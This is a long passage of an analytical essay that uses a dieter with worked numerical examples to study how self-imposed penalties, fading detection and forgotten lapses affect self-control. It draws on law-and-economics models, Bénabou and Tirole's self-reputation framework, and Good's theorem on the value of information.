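Here is a small model, with invented numbers, of someone who notices fewer of her lapses as the penalty rises. Let p be the penalty for eating a biscuit, measured in the same units as the temptation to eat one. Her detection rate is 1 − p/10, so she notices every lapse when there is no penalty and none when the penalty is 10. Her temptations are spread evenly in strength from 0 to 5. She gives in whenever a temptation is stronger than the expected penalty, p × (1 − p/10).

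Suppose she plans the rule during a week without penalties, when she notices every biscuit she eats, and assumes that this will continue. A penalty of 5 would then match her strongest temptation, so she chooses 5 and expects no lapses. Once the penalty is in force, however, she notices only half of her lapses. The expected penalty is therefore 2.5, and she gives in to half of all temptations.

| Penalty | Detection rate | Expected penalty | Lapses per 100 temptations | Lapses she notices |
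|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 68 | 54 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 68 | 14 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

As the penalty rises to 5, she eats fewer biscuits and her records improve. Above 5, her records keep improving even though she eats more. She gives in equally often at penalties of 2 and 8, but at 8 she notices only a quarter as many lapses.

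Detection doesn't have to fall in a straight line for the argument to hold. With any other curve, raising the penalty deters more lapses as long as a 1 per cent increase in the penalty reduces detection by less than 1 per cent. But detection does have to keep falling, because if she always noticed at least half her lapses, a penalty of 10 would deter all of them.

Unnoticed lapses may also do more harm than noticed ones, since she can't eat less at supper to make up for a biscuit she doesn't know about. In a later chapter, *The Downside of Willpower* (2001), Ainslie observes that every device for self-control has a similar drawback. Someone tied to a mast can't row, and someone who blocks attention or memory may miss vital information.

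To include this cost in the model, suppose that each lapse costs her 1 and an unnoticed lapse costs k more. Her average cost per temptation is then

cost = (share of temptations that win) × (1 + k × p/10).

The best penalty is 5 when k is 0, about 4.1 when k is 1, and about 3.3 when k is 2. At a k of about 2.4, the best penalty drops abruptly from 2.9 to zero, and it stays at zero for higher values of k. When k is 1, any penalty above about 7.1 is worse than no penalty. These figures leave out the desserts she misses, and counting them would favour even milder penalties.

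### How better records lead to harsher penalties

With k at 1, her original penalty of 5 was a reasonable choice, and less of a danger than what she does next. She loses 0.75 per temptation with it, compared with 0.73 with the best penalty and 1 with none.

She expected no lapses but has noticed 25 lapses per 100 temptations. If she still believes she notices every lapse, she will conclude that her temptations are stronger than she thought. If a penalty of 5 fails a quarter of the time, her temptations would range up to about 6.7, so she raises the penalty to 6.7. If she keeps reasoning this way, her diet develops as follows.

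| Penalty | Lapses she notices, per 100 temptations | Actual lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 6.7 | 19 | 56 |
| 8.2 | 13 | 70 |
| 9.4 | 5 | 88 |
| 9.9 | Fewer than 1 | 98 |

Each increase seems to help, though less than she expected. After four increases, she eats nearly every biscuit that tempts her, yet has an almost perfect record. Her loss per temptation has risen to about 1.96, nearly twice what it would be if she had never made the rule.

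*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) analyses the same difficulty in law enforcement. In its model, an authority pays an inspector to catch offenders but sees only how many the inspector catches. Potential offenders know how closely the inspector is watching. In a simple case, people's gains from the offence are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fine is 1. If the inspector catches a share m of offenders, a share 1 − m of the population offends, so the inspector catches a share m × (1 − m) of the population.

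An inspector who catches 20 per cent of offenders therefore faces 80 offenders in every 100 people and catches 16, while one who catches 80 per cent faces 20 offenders and also catches 16, so the authority cannot tell the two apart by counting detections. Inspectors who care only about their pay and their own effort will always choose the 20 per cent rate, because it takes less effort. Buechel and Muehlheusser prove that no payment based on detections can then induce the inspector to catch more than half the offenders, so at least half the population offends. A higher fine deters more people at any given detection rate, but it also lowers the maximum rate that such payments can induce. In this case the two effects cancel, and the lowest achievable offence rate stays at one half. With other distributions of gains, a higher fine can produce more offences.

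The dieter is the authority when she reviews her week, the potential offender when she opens the biscuit tin, and the inspector in between. This helps explain how, in the penalty model, she can respond to her true detection rate when tempted but misjudge it when planning. She doesn't need a belief about the rate to respond to it. If biscuits seldom lead to a missed dessert, she can learn from experience to fear eating them less, just as Ainslie thinks people learn to look away.

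### Does harsher punishment reduce detection?

The fall in detection is an assumption, and the best evidence about it comes from courts and regulators. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that raising a fine costs nothing while catching people is expensive, so a government should catch few offenders and fine them as much as possible. He treated the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it as independent.

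Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that if juries have to be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, conviction becomes less likely as the penalty rises, so the harshest penalties may encourage crime. This is the closest precedent for the dieter's model.

Historical evidence supports the link. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from 1772 to 1871. Punishments became milder when Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another, and when the American Revolution temporarily stopped the transportation of convicts. Juries then became more likely to convict, and the effect was large and permanent. Hjalmarsson explains in an American Economic Association article that people may be less willing to apply a punishment they consider too harsh.

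But these juries had heard the evidence and declined to convict, like a dieter who sees the biscuit and decides that it doesn't count. Their verdicts are weaker evidence about a dieter who never notices the biscuit.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that the highest possible fine is not always best if offenders can spend money to avoid being caught. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extended the analysis and found that harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests but more crimes. The dieter's records and conduct diverge in the same way when the penalty is above 5. Langlais also found that the highest fine is still efficient under some conditions, because he counts the costs of enforcement and of deterring too much as well as the number of crimes.

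Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) applied a similar idea to companies that fix prices. In their model, tougher fines lead the companies to put more effort into hiding, which lowers the chance of detection and can lead them to overcharge by more. This happens only if the authorities also run a leniency programme, which reduces the punishment of companies that confess. These results are theoretical, so they don't show how often harsher punishment reduces detection in practice.

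Buechel and Muehlheusser's work also contains a reason to expect the opposite in some people. They consider inspectors who dislike crime itself. Let r be the payment for each detection, β the inspector's dislike of crime and c the cost of watching. In the simple case above, the inspector chooses to catch this share of offenders:

m = (r + β) / (2 × (r + c)).

Suppose c is 1. When r is zero, an inspector with β of 0.5 catches 25 per cent of offenders, and one with β of 1.5 catches 75 per cent. If the authority instead charges inspectors 0.5 for each detection, the first inspector stops monitoring. The second catches every offender, because closer monitoring deters offending and so leaves fewer detections to pay for.

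A dieter who gives up dessert for each lapse she detects also penalises herself for detecting it. If she cares enough about avoiding biscuits apart from the penalty, it may make her more watchful, like the people Ainslie describes who scrutinise every choice, but if she mainly minds losing dessert, she is more likely to stop looking for lapses. The falling detection rate in the penalty model therefore fits only some people, and we can't tell how many from the surveys Ainslie cites.

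### The probability that should have varied

The formula for a policy's value multiplies the probability of each observation, given the policy, by the average utility that goes with it. At each temptation, the dieter can make one of two observations. She either notices a lapse or doesn't. When she planned the rule, she allowed for the penalty's effect on how often she would eat a biscuit, but she assumed it wouldn't change the probability that she would notice eating one. If her detection does fall, her mistake was to use a probability measured in a week without penalties, which was accurate only for that week.

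The mistake affects both parts of the formula. With a penalty of 5 and k = 1, her calculation differs from the correct one as follows.

| | Her calculation | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| She notices a lapse | 0% | 25% |
| She notices no lapse | 100% | 75% |
| Chance of a hidden lapse when she notices none | 0 | 1/3 |
| Average cost per temptation | 0 | 0.75 |

The correct loss is 0.25 × 1 for the lapses she notices, plus 0.75 × 1/3 × 2 for those she misses. She misjudged both how often she would notice nothing and how likely it was that she had lapsed when she noticed nothing. A harsher penalty makes a clean record weaker evidence that she kept the rule. With a penalty of 2, she has lapsed on about 30 per cent of the occasions when she notices nothing. With a penalty of 8, the figure is 63 per cent.

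She chose a rule in advance instead of judging each act separately. But someone who compares whole policies can still go wrong if she calculates a policy's value with probabilities that hold under a different policy.

### The driver and the dieter's attention

The dieter can also make this mistake at the level of a single act, after she has noticed a biscuit. She tends to notice her lapses only if she can expect to be lenient about them, so she is wrong to think that a harsh response is harmless because she already has the information. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker makes a similar mistake when she reaches the city and sees no reason to pay for a ride she has already had, since the driver gives rides only to people he expects to pay. Ainslie wrote before timeless decision theory existed, so this comparison reconstructs his argument in the theory's terms and is not his own.

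Suppose that punishing a lapse she has noticed is worth 0.2 to the dieter, perhaps because it makes her more careful for the rest of the day. Suppose also that if she punishes lapses, she notices only half of them instead of all of them, and that she loses 1 for each lapse she misses. Ignore any effect on how many biscuits she eats. Once she has noticed a lapse, she does better by punishing it. But over 100 lapses, a policy of punishing gains her 10 from the 50 she notices and loses her 50 from the 50 she misses, so she ends up 40 worse off than if she were always lenient. She has to give up the benefit of punishing to be someone who notices her lapses, just as the traveller has to pay $1,000 in the city to be someone the driver will pick up.

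The comparison with the traveller fits some penalties better than others. In the evening the dieter wants her dessert, so she gives up nothing by being lenient. The conflict is sharper for someone who responds to a lapse with anger or disgust at herself, because she wants to be harsh when she learns of the lapse, much as the traveller wants to keep her money.

The dieter also deals with her own attention every day, whereas the traveller meets the driver once. If she learns to look away because of past punishments, punishing today's lapse will make her miss some of tomorrow's. A causal decision theorist can foresee this and be lenient without using TDT or UDT.

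The theories could disagree about the final lapse of a diet that ends on a fixed date. A causal theorist punishes it, because there are no later lapses for her to notice. A UDT reasoner asks whether she would have noticed this lapse if her policy had been to punish it. If her attention depends only on how she treated earlier lapses, she would have, so she punishes it too. But if she noticed it partly because she correctly expected to be lenient this time, she should stay lenient. Ainslie's account of trial and error suggests that past treatment shapes attention. People can also anticipate how they will react, so both probably play a part, but his account gives no way to tell how much each contributes.

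### Can policy-level reasoning avoid the trap?

If k is 1, a UDT 1.1 reasoner would choose a penalty of about 4.1 and would not raise it just because her records were improving. But she can do this only if her prior correctly relates the penalty to her detection rate.

She can't discover that relationship from her records alone. If she noticed every lapse, the number she recorded per 100 temptations would equal the number of temptations stronger than the penalty. Her recorded lapses fall steadily from 100 at a penalty of 0 to none at 10. Someone who noticed every lapse would record exactly the same numbers if 46 per cent of their temptations were weaker than 2 and 14 per cent were stronger than 8. The dieter could try every penalty between 0 and 10, keep careful notes, and still be unable to tell whether she was overlooking lapses or had a few very strong temptations. To find out, she needs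 evidence that doesn't depend on her noticing lapses, such as her weight.

If she does know the relationship, she avoids the mistake in planning, but what she can achieve still depends on whether she controls her attention. Her policy can respond to a biscuit only after she has noticed it. If she can choose to pay attention, her policy can include watching carefully whatever the penalty. She would then notice any lapse, so a penalty of 5 deters them all. If she can't, she has to treat her attention as part of her circumstances, as the traveller treats the driver. The best penalty she can set is then 4.1, and she still gives in to about 52 per cent of temptations and misses about 41 per cent of those lapses.

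People seem to be somewhere in between. The dieter can decide to write down every biscuit she eats, but that is another personal rule, which she can also break without noticing. If she punishes herself for each missing entry, she has a motive to overlook those too. Ainslie similarly says that the arrangement for ignoring lapses must itself go undetected.

TDT can help only if the same reasoning produces both the lapse and the failure to notice it. Someone who thinks "a broken biscuit can't matter" may use that thought to justify both eating the biscuit and leaving it out of her diary. If she rejects the thought, she changes both. But if she learned to look away by trial and error, her deliberation doesn't produce that habit, so deciding as though she were setting the output of her deliberation won't directly change it.

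The dieter may never want to abandon her penalty, so in one sense she has the stability that Demski and colleagues tried to prove. The penalty stops working because her attention changes in ways she neither chose nor knows about. A proof that an agent will keep its policy doesn't ensure that the agent will keep getting the observations the policy needs.

A reasoner who knows what fraction of her lapses she notices can estimate how many she has had. In the penalty model, she should double the number she has noticed if the penalty is 5, and multiply it by five if the penalty is 8. At 8 the estimate rests on few observations, so a single missed or misremembered biscuit changes it a lot. At 10 she notices no lapses however many biscuits she eats, so she can't estimate the total this way. Bénabou and Tirole also treat self-serving distortions of memory, including forgotten lapses, as a limit on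 how well people can regulate themselves.

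## A model of self-control with forgotten lapses

In the penalty model, the dieter noticed fewer lapses because punishing them gave her a motive not to notice. Bénabou and Tirole instead treat the probability that a person remembers a lapse, λ, as fixed, and ask how much self-control she can have given that probability. Their model has no self-imposed penalty like skipping dessert. A remembered lapse harms her only by lowering her confidence in her own willpower, a mechanism they call self-reputation.

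### Two days and two temptations

The model has two periods, such as the two days of a weekend, each with a morning and an afternoon. In the morning the dieter decides whether to try. If she doesn't, she eats what she likes and gets an immediate reward, a. If she tries, she faces a craving in the afternoon. She can persevere, enduring discomfort c for a later benefit B, or give in and get a smaller later benefit b.

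Let a = 1, b = 2, B = 6, c = 3 and δ = 0.9. Seen in advance, a day without trying is worth 1, a day on which she tries and gives in is worth 2, and a day on which she perseveres is worth 6 − 3 = 3. Sunday counts 0.9 times as much as Saturday.

Temptation distorts these values. In the morning she multiplies everything that comes later by γ = 0.4, so an immediate 1 weighs as much as a later 2.5. In the afternoon she multiplies later benefits by her strength of will, β, which is 0.9 if she is strong-willed and 0.7 if she is weak-willed. The craving therefore weighs as much as a later 3/0.9 ≈ 3.33 or 3/0.7 ≈ 4.29. The morning temptation is stronger with these numbers, whereas Bénabou and Tirole usually describe the afternoon temptation as stronger, but their results don't require that.

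She doesn't know which type she is. Her confidence, ρ, is the probability she assigns to being strong-willed. During a craving she feels how strong her will is, but by the next day she can't recall the feeling and has to judge from what she did. If she persevered on Saturday, she remembers no lapse. If she gave in, she remembers the lapse with probability λ, and otherwise she can't tell that Saturday from one on which she persevered.

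A UDT 1.1 reasoner who could choose for the whole weekend would both try and persevere on each day, and her memory would make no difference. But in this model, each self chooses separately.

### What the weak-willed dieter stands to lose

On Sunday afternoon there is no later day to worry about. Persevering brings an extra B − b = 4, so a strong-willed dieter holds out and a weak-willed one gives in. On Sunday morning, trying is therefore worth 3 to her if she is strong and 2 if she is weak, while eating freely tempts her as much as 2.5 would. She tries only if her confidence is above the level ρ* at which

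ρ* × (B − c) + (1 − ρ*) × b = a/γ.

With these numbers ρ* is 0.5.

On Saturday afternoon the strong-willed dieter perseveres again. The weak-willed one has a reason to copy her, because a remembered lapse may put her off trying on Sunday. If β_L is the weak-willed dieter's strength of will, she perseveres when

c/β_L − (B − b) ≤ δ × λ × (V_clean − V_lapse).

The left-hand side is her net loss from resisting, here 4.29 − 4 ≈ 0.29. V_clean is Sunday's value to her if she remembers no lapse, and V_lapse is its value if she remembers one. Since a strong-willed dieter never gives in, a remembered lapse proves she is weak. She then doesn't try on Sunday and gets 1, when even a failed attempt would have given her 2. The right-hand side is at most 0.9 × λ × 1, so she perseveres only if λ is above about 0.32.

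As in the penalty model, her deterrent is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. But this penalty is credible, unlike the threats in the earlier example of someone choosing between 3, 2 and 0. Sunday's self gives up because she prefers to eat freely once her confidence has fallen, not to punish Saturday's self.

### How confidence and memory determine self-control

Bénabou and Tirole's Proposition 1 says that, if λ is high enough for the penalty to matter, there is only one equilibrium. What the weak-willed dieter does on Saturday afternoon depends on where her confidence lies in relation to ρ* and to a lower threshold,

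(1 − λ) × ρ* / (1 − λ × ρ*).

- At ρ* or above, she always perseveres. She will try on Sunday as long as she remembers no lapse, and she doesn't want to put that at risk.
- Between the two thresholds, she perseveres some of the time.
- At the lower threshold or below, she always gives in. Remembering no lapse could not raise her confidence above ρ*, so she has nothing to protect.

Below a certain level of confidence, which is always lower than ρ*, she doesn't try on Saturday at all.

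In the middle case, suppose her confidence is 0.4. If weak-willed dieters always persevered, a clean memory would be no evidence of her type. Her confidence would stay at 0.4 and she wouldn't try on Sunday whatever she had done, so she would have no reason to persevere. But if weak-willed dieters always gave in and usually remembered it, a clean memory would be good evidence of a strong will. She would then certainly try on Sunday, which would make persevering worthwhile. In equilibrium she perseveres with the probability that makes a clean memory raise her confidence to exactly 0.5.

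Among 100 such dieters, 40 are strong-willed and 60 are weak-willed. A dieter who remembers no lapse on Sunday has a 50 per cent chance of being strong-willed only if 40 of the weak-willed also remember none, so the other 20 must remember one. If people remember 90 per cent of lapses, about 22 of the weak-willed must give in, and 63 per cent of them persevere. If people remember half, 40 must give in and only 33 per cent persevere. If people remember a third (λ = 1/3), all 60 give in.

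Better recall also makes Sunday's self try less often when her confidence is exactly 0.5. At that confidence, she is indifferent between trying and not trying, and she tries just often enough to leave Saturday's weak-willed self indifferent too. When she remembers lapses more reliably, a smaller loss is enough to deter them.

| λ | Weak-willed dieter perseveres on Saturday | Dieter with a clean memory tries on Sunday | Average value of the weekend |
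|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 32% | 4.04 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 35% | 4.06 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 4.19 |
| 0.4 | 17% | 79% | 4.26 |
| 0.3 | Nobody tries | Nobody tries | 1.90 |

The last column gives the value, judged in advance and free of temptation, for someone with a 40 per cent chance of being strong-willed. Bénabou and Tirole prove that remembering every lapse is better than remembering none, as the table also shows. In their slides on the paper they call full recall optimal, but in the article they note that well-being may not rise steadily with λ when confidence is below ρ*. In this example it falls once λ is above a third, because the Sunday attempts she gives up are worth more than the Saturday restraint she gains. Someone with a confidence of 0.6 would not face this trade-off, since she would always persevere on Saturday once λ was above 0.32.

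The model also gives a reason to be careful with outside enforcement. Suppose strict parents make the dieter persevere on Saturday. She learns nothing about herself, her confidence stays at 0.4, and on Sunday she doesn't try. If they had left her alone, with a λ of 0.9, she would have had a 28 per cent chance of trying. Compulsion lowers the value of her weekend from 4.06 to 3.9. But it helps someone with so little confidence that she would never have tried, and makes no difference to someone who would have persevered anyway.

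### Four kinds of rule

So far a lapse has always been a sign of weakness, but even a strong-willed person sometimes has good reason to give in, for instance when a host has made a special dessert. Bénabou and Tirole therefore add hard days, on which resisting takes more effort. To isolate the effect of excuses, they now assume that the dieter remembers every lapse. With probability ν, she correctly remembers an easy day as easy. Otherwise she can't rule out that it was hard. If ν is low, she can nearly always find a plausible excuse.

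Four patterns of behaviour are then possible on Saturday, apart from mixtures of them.

| Rule | Strong-willed, easy day | Strong-willed, hard day | Weak-willed, easy day | Weak-willed, hard day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Perseveres | Gives in | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Perseveres | Gives in | Perseveres | Gives in |
| Bright-line | Perseveres | Perseveres | Perseveres | Gives in |
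| Compulsive | Perseveres | Perseveres | Gives in | Gives in |

The flexible rule is often the most desirable, but it depends on reliable excuses. Suppose four days in five are easy, and resisting has a cost of 3 on an easy day, as before, and 5.5 on a hard day, which is too much for either type. Trying is now less attractive, so the confidence needed on Sunday rises to 62.5 per cent. A dieter who is 70 per cent confident can keep the flexible rule if ν is 1. She can then give in on a hard day without harming her reputation, though giving in on an easy day would ruin it.

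If ν is 0, the rule fails. When everyone gives in on all hard days and no easy ones, a lapse is no evidence of weakness, so the dieter will try on Sunday whether or not she lapsed. A weak-willed dieter then loses nothing by giving in on an easy day. But once weak-willed dieters do this, lapses become evidence of weakness again, so the equilibrium is a compromise. The more a dieter trusts herself, the more readily she believes her own excuses, and the less reason she has not to invent them. The weak-willed dieter perseveres on 90 per cent of easy days when her confidence is 70 per cent, on 65 per cent when it is 80 per cent, and on none when it is 90 per cent.

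The bright-line rule allows no excuses, so a strong-willed dieter may persevere on a hard day when she would do better to give in. Suppose a hard day subtracts only 4.5 from the value of persevering. Persevering is then worth 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 and giving in is worth 2, but she holds out because a lapse would make her think she was weak. The benefit is that the same strictness restrains her on easy days if she turns out to be weak-willed. With a confidence of 70 per cent and reliable excuses, either the flexible or the bright-line rule can last, depending on how severely she expects to judge herself. Below 62.5 per cent the flexible rule can't last, so whatever restraint she achieves requires rigidity.

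Under a compulsive rule she makes that sacrifice without gaining any restraint. If the weak-willed dieter's strength of will is 0.6 instead of 0.7, no loss of reputation is enough to stop her giving in, even on easy days. The strong-willed dieter still perseveres on hard days, but only to prove that she isn't weak. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, whose self-denial can look like excessive patience although it comes from a fear of having too little patience.

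Unreliable excuses make this worse. If the dieter can trust her memory of which days were hard, she can safely forgive herself at 62.5 per cent confidence, but if she can't, she needs about 89 per cent, because any lapse might have happened on an easy day. Forgetting and excuses both lowered the dieter's detection rate in the earlier discussion of lapse districts, but here their effects differ. Forgetting weakens the motive to resist, whereas unreliable excuses loosen a weak-willed person's control and can make a strong-willed person more rigid. Someone trapped in harmful compulsion might be better off forgetting her lapses altogether.

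### When an honest diary enforces itself

If remembering lapses better can strengthen self-control, a person might try keeping a record of them. Behaviour therapists have long observed that patients who record their impulsive acts commit fewer of them. Bénabou and Tirole also cite Dilip Soman's finding that shoppers recalled recent spending much better if they had paid by cheque, and so had written down the amount, than if they had used a credit card. Charles Darwin immediately wrote down any fact that went against his theories, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

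A dieter who gives in on Saturday has a reason not to write it down, because that evening she would rather her Sunday self didn't know. In Bénabou and Tirole's extended model, she doesn't have to write it down, provided she records her successes. On Saturday evening she can write in a diary that she persevered, write that she gave in, or leave the page blank. A true entry lowers her payoff by e, a convincing lie lowers it by f, and a blank page has no direct effect on it. On Sunday she reads the diary with probability μ. Whether or not she reads it, something else reminds her of a lapse with probability λ.

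In the model's equilibrium, a dieter who persevered writes that down, and one who gave in leaves the page blank. The dieter's Sunday self takes a blank page to mean that he gave in. He has no need to write "I gave in", because that would take effort and reveal nothing more.

The arrangement has to satisfy several conditions. Lying must cost the weak-willed dieter more than it gains her, which is certain if

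f/β_L > δ × (1 − λ) × μ × (b − a).

A false entry helps only if nothing else reminds her of the lapse and she reads the diary, so the formula includes the factor (1 − λ) × μ. With λ and μ both at 0.9, the penalty for a lie has to exceed about 0.06. If λ is 0.5, the threshold is five times as high, about 0.28, because she is less likely to remember the lapse without the diary and so gains more by falsifying it.

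A true entry must also take little enough effort that she is still willing to persevere and then write, but enough effort that the diary leaves her better off. Sunday's self still tries just often enough to make the weak-willed dieter indifferent on Saturday. That dieter now has to be compensated for writing as well as for resisting, so the more effort an entry takes, the more often Sunday's self tries. In the original example, with a confidence of 0.4 and with λ and μ at 0.9, e has to lie between about 0.07 and 0.37.

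If e is 0.2, the weak-willed dieter perseveres on 67 per cent of Saturdays instead of 63 per cent. The gain is larger on Sunday, when a strong-willed dieter's chance of trying rises from 35 to 63 per cent. Bénabou and Tirole prove that both types are better off with the diary under these conditions. With these numbers, however, the conditions can't all hold unless λ is above about 0.61, even if the dieter always reads the diary. Their result therefore applies to people who would remember most of their lapses anyway, but not to those who need the most help.

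The argument so far assumes that b is greater than a, so that trying and giving in is better than not trying. If b is smaller than a, as with an ambitious project that is worthless unless finished, a weak-willed person doesn't want her later self to be overconfident, so she willingly records her failures as a warning.

Bénabou and Tirole interpret resolutions in the same way. Someone who resolves to save $500 a month also commits, perhaps implicitly, to checking her accounts. A solemn oath or a memorable date makes her more likely to remember the resolution later, which raises μ. She can also resolve to process less information. The rule "never look for excuses" can enforce itself if she would remember searching for one and would take the search as a sign that she had no real excuse.

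The diary doesn't help with biscuits the dieter never noticed eating. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, she knows on Saturday evening what she did on Saturday afternoon, and any forgetting happens overnight. But if she never noticed the lapse, she will sincerely record a success, and the penalty for lying won't prevent this because she believes the entry is true.

### A perfect memory and a mistaken self-view

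Even someone who remembers every lapse may misunderstand why it happened. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2024) models a person who remembers all her actions but not her reasons for them, and who is convinced that she has more self-control than she does. Bénabou and Tirole's dieter is unsure of her willpower and learns about it from her behaviour, but this person never doubts hers, so she draws conclusions about something else from her behaviour.

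Suppose the pleasure of eating starts at 5 on an average day and falls by 1 with each biscuit, and each biscuit does 3 units of later harm. The dieter thinks she gives later harm a weight of 0.9, but when tempted she gives it only 0.7. She therefore expects to eat 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.3 biscuits a day, but actually eats 5 − 0.7 × 3 = 2.9. Since she is sure of her self-control, she concludes that she enjoys biscuits more than she thought.

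That belief makes her eat more. Suppose that in judging how much she will enjoy a biscuit, she gives half the weight to how she feels that day and half to what she believes about an average day. Her estimate of the average pleasure keeps rising until it reaches 6.2. She then expects to eat 6.2 − 2.7 = 3.5 biscuits. When she chooses, her estimate averages (6.2 + 5)/2 = 5.6, so she eats 5.6 − 2.1 = 3.5. Her forecast is now right, so she has no reason in her record to change her mind. Heidhues and colleagues call this a self-observation equilibrium.

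She would have eaten 2.9 if she had known how weak her self-control was, and 2 if she had given later harm its full weight. Her flattering view of her self-control has moved her further from how she wants to behave. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this happens whenever new information about the average case and about the present occasion would push her choice in the same direction, as it does for eating, smoking or exercise. It need not happen with decisions about timing. A person deciding whether to work now or later may conclude from her delays that she is usually very busy. She then sees an ordinary day as relatively free and does some work.

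The mistake shows when circumstances change. If she learns that each biscuit does 4 units of harm instead of 3, she expects to cut down by 0.9 biscuits but cuts down by only 0.7. If she starts a different diet, where the old lesson about biscuits doesn't apply, she begins as overoptimistic as before.

Heidhues and colleagues find some support in a study of payday-loan borrowers by Hunt Allcott and colleagues. The study estimated that inexperienced borrowers gave the future a weight of 0.73 but believed they gave it 0.92. If people simply learned the truth about themselves, the belief should have fallen towards 0.73. Instead, both estimates were 0.86 among experienced borrowers, which is closer to the original belief and fits the idea that they had explained their behaviour to themselves in some other way. Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers understood their self-control all along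 and learned only how costly repayment was. That suggestion doesn't easily explain why experienced borrowers still overestimated how much they would respond to a new incentive to borrow less.

Raising λ to 1 may therefore not be enough for the dieter. Her biscuit count and her forecast for next week can both be accurate while her explanation is wrong, and she will choose her next rule based on that explanation.

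### Can λ stand for not noticing?

Bénabou and Tirole's assumption that people forget failures and remember successes has good support. Using data on gym attendance, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2023), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, found that people were more likely to remember going than staying away. Those who most overestimated their past attendance also overestimated their future attendance more, and would pay less for something to motivate them. Forgetting lapses can therefore make a person less interested in devices that might help her.

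It is less certain how people interpret a clean memory. In the model, Sunday's self knows that she forgets and allows for it. With a λ of 0.5 in the original example, 40 strong-willed and 40 weak-willed dieters reach Sunday remembering no lapse, but 20 of the weak-willed ones did lapse. Someone who took her clean memory at face value would leave out those 20 and put her chance of being strong-willed at 67 per cent instead of 50. Bénabou and Henkel (2025) review the experiments in *Identity as Self-Image* and conclude that people are at least partly naive in this way. In the 2024 version of the gym study, Sial and colleagues show that asymmetric recall can sustain mistaken beliefs about self-control in the long run.

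The two-day horizon is a smaller problem, though it makes the model harsh. In the basic version, one remembered lapse proves for good that a person is weak, and only one decision affects her reputation. Real dieters lapse, recover and try again, and the version with hard days allows for this. A longer diet would also put more future days at stake, which would strengthen the motive to persevere.

The model's most serious limit is that λ is a fixed number. In an experiment by Florian Zimmermann that Bénabou and Henkel describe, people took an intelligence test and received imperfect feedback on how they ranked. Those who got bad news took it into account if asked immediately, but a month later they had largely stopped doing so. When Zimmermann offered ten times as much for a correct answer, they took much more account of the bad news, while people who had received good news answered as before.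 People evidently still remembered some of the bad news, and how much of it they retrieved depended on what they stood to gain.

Recall may also depend on temptation. According to Virginia Tech's *Battling for Balance* (2017), the marketing researcher Frank May found that a chance to indulge can distort people's memories of their past behaviour to justify a treat, especially if they are impulsive. In the model, λ would then be lowest on Sunday morning, when she needs it, and lower for weak-willed dieters than for strong-willed ones.

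None of these experiments measured whether people forget more lapses when they have more to lose by remembering them, but suppose they do. Let p be the chance that a dieter with a clean memory tries on Sunday, which is what she stands to lose by remembering a lapse. Suppose also that λ = 1 − s × p, so that recall falls as the stake rises. The weak-willed dieter in the original example perseveres only if 0.9 × p × (1 − s × p) is at least 0.29. If s is 0.7, a p of 0.48 is enough, and she remembers two thirds of her lapses. If s is 0.8, no value of p is enough, because beyond a certain point raising p reduces recall so much that deterrence weakens. Self-reputation then fails for the same reason as the dieter's dessert penalty, even though she has set herself no punishment.

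## When a reasoner is better off not knowing

In the example of the weekend diet, a dieter who remembered every lapse did slightly worse on average than one who remembered only 40 per cent of them (4.04 against 4.26). This is odd, because it seems the first dieter could have ignored any memory that didn't help her. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers a person's expected utility. So if someone is better off not knowing, at least one of those assumptions must be false.

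### Good's theorem

Suppose you can either choose an act now or first learn the answer to some question for free. Let P(k) be the probability that the answer is k, and EU(A given k) the expected utility of act A in the light of that answer. The two options are then worth:

choosing now = the maximum, over acts A, of [the sum, over answers k, of P(k) × EU(A given k)]

learning first = the sum, over answers k, of P(k) × [the maximum, over acts A, of EU(A given k)]

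If you learn the answer before choosing, you can take the best act for each possible answer instead of the same act for all of them. For each answer, that act is at least as good as the one you would have chosen without knowing, so the average is at least as good too.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the value of information with a bet on a racehorse, which wins or loses you $1. If you think the horse has an even chance of winning, your expected gain from betting is zero. Suppose a tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the horse wins 80 per cent of the time when he forecasts a win and 20 per cent when he forecasts a loss. If you listen first, you bet only when he forecasts a win, and your expected gain is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = $0.30. The tip may be wrong, but you should still expect to gain from hearing it.

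The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Learning costs nothing and doesn't change how much you would value each outcome.
- Whether you look has no bearing on the events that decide how your acts turn out.
- The possible answers exclude one another, and you learn exactly which one is true.
- You have a single probability for each event, and you update it correctly on the answer.
- You then maximise expected utility, with the same utilities you have now.

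Some exceptions to Good's theorem are easy to explain. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines someone who can read a plot summary before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The summary would spoil the novel, so it is sensible for her not to read it. Wheeler describes a traditional defence of the theorem, according to which learning has a hidden downside in every apparent exception. That is plausible for the novel, but when the downside comes from what you will do with the information, you need a theory of how you will choose to identify it.

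Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample involves inexact observation. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and you can read its position at a glance only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so your evidence favours an even number although the true one is odd. If the hand is at an even number, your evidence favours odd. Someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 on odd and the other $1 on even. Without looking, you would buy neither. After looking, you are 67 per cent confident of the wrong answer, so you buy the losing bet every time. You can't correct for this because you don't know exactly what your evidence is. If you knew it was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53.

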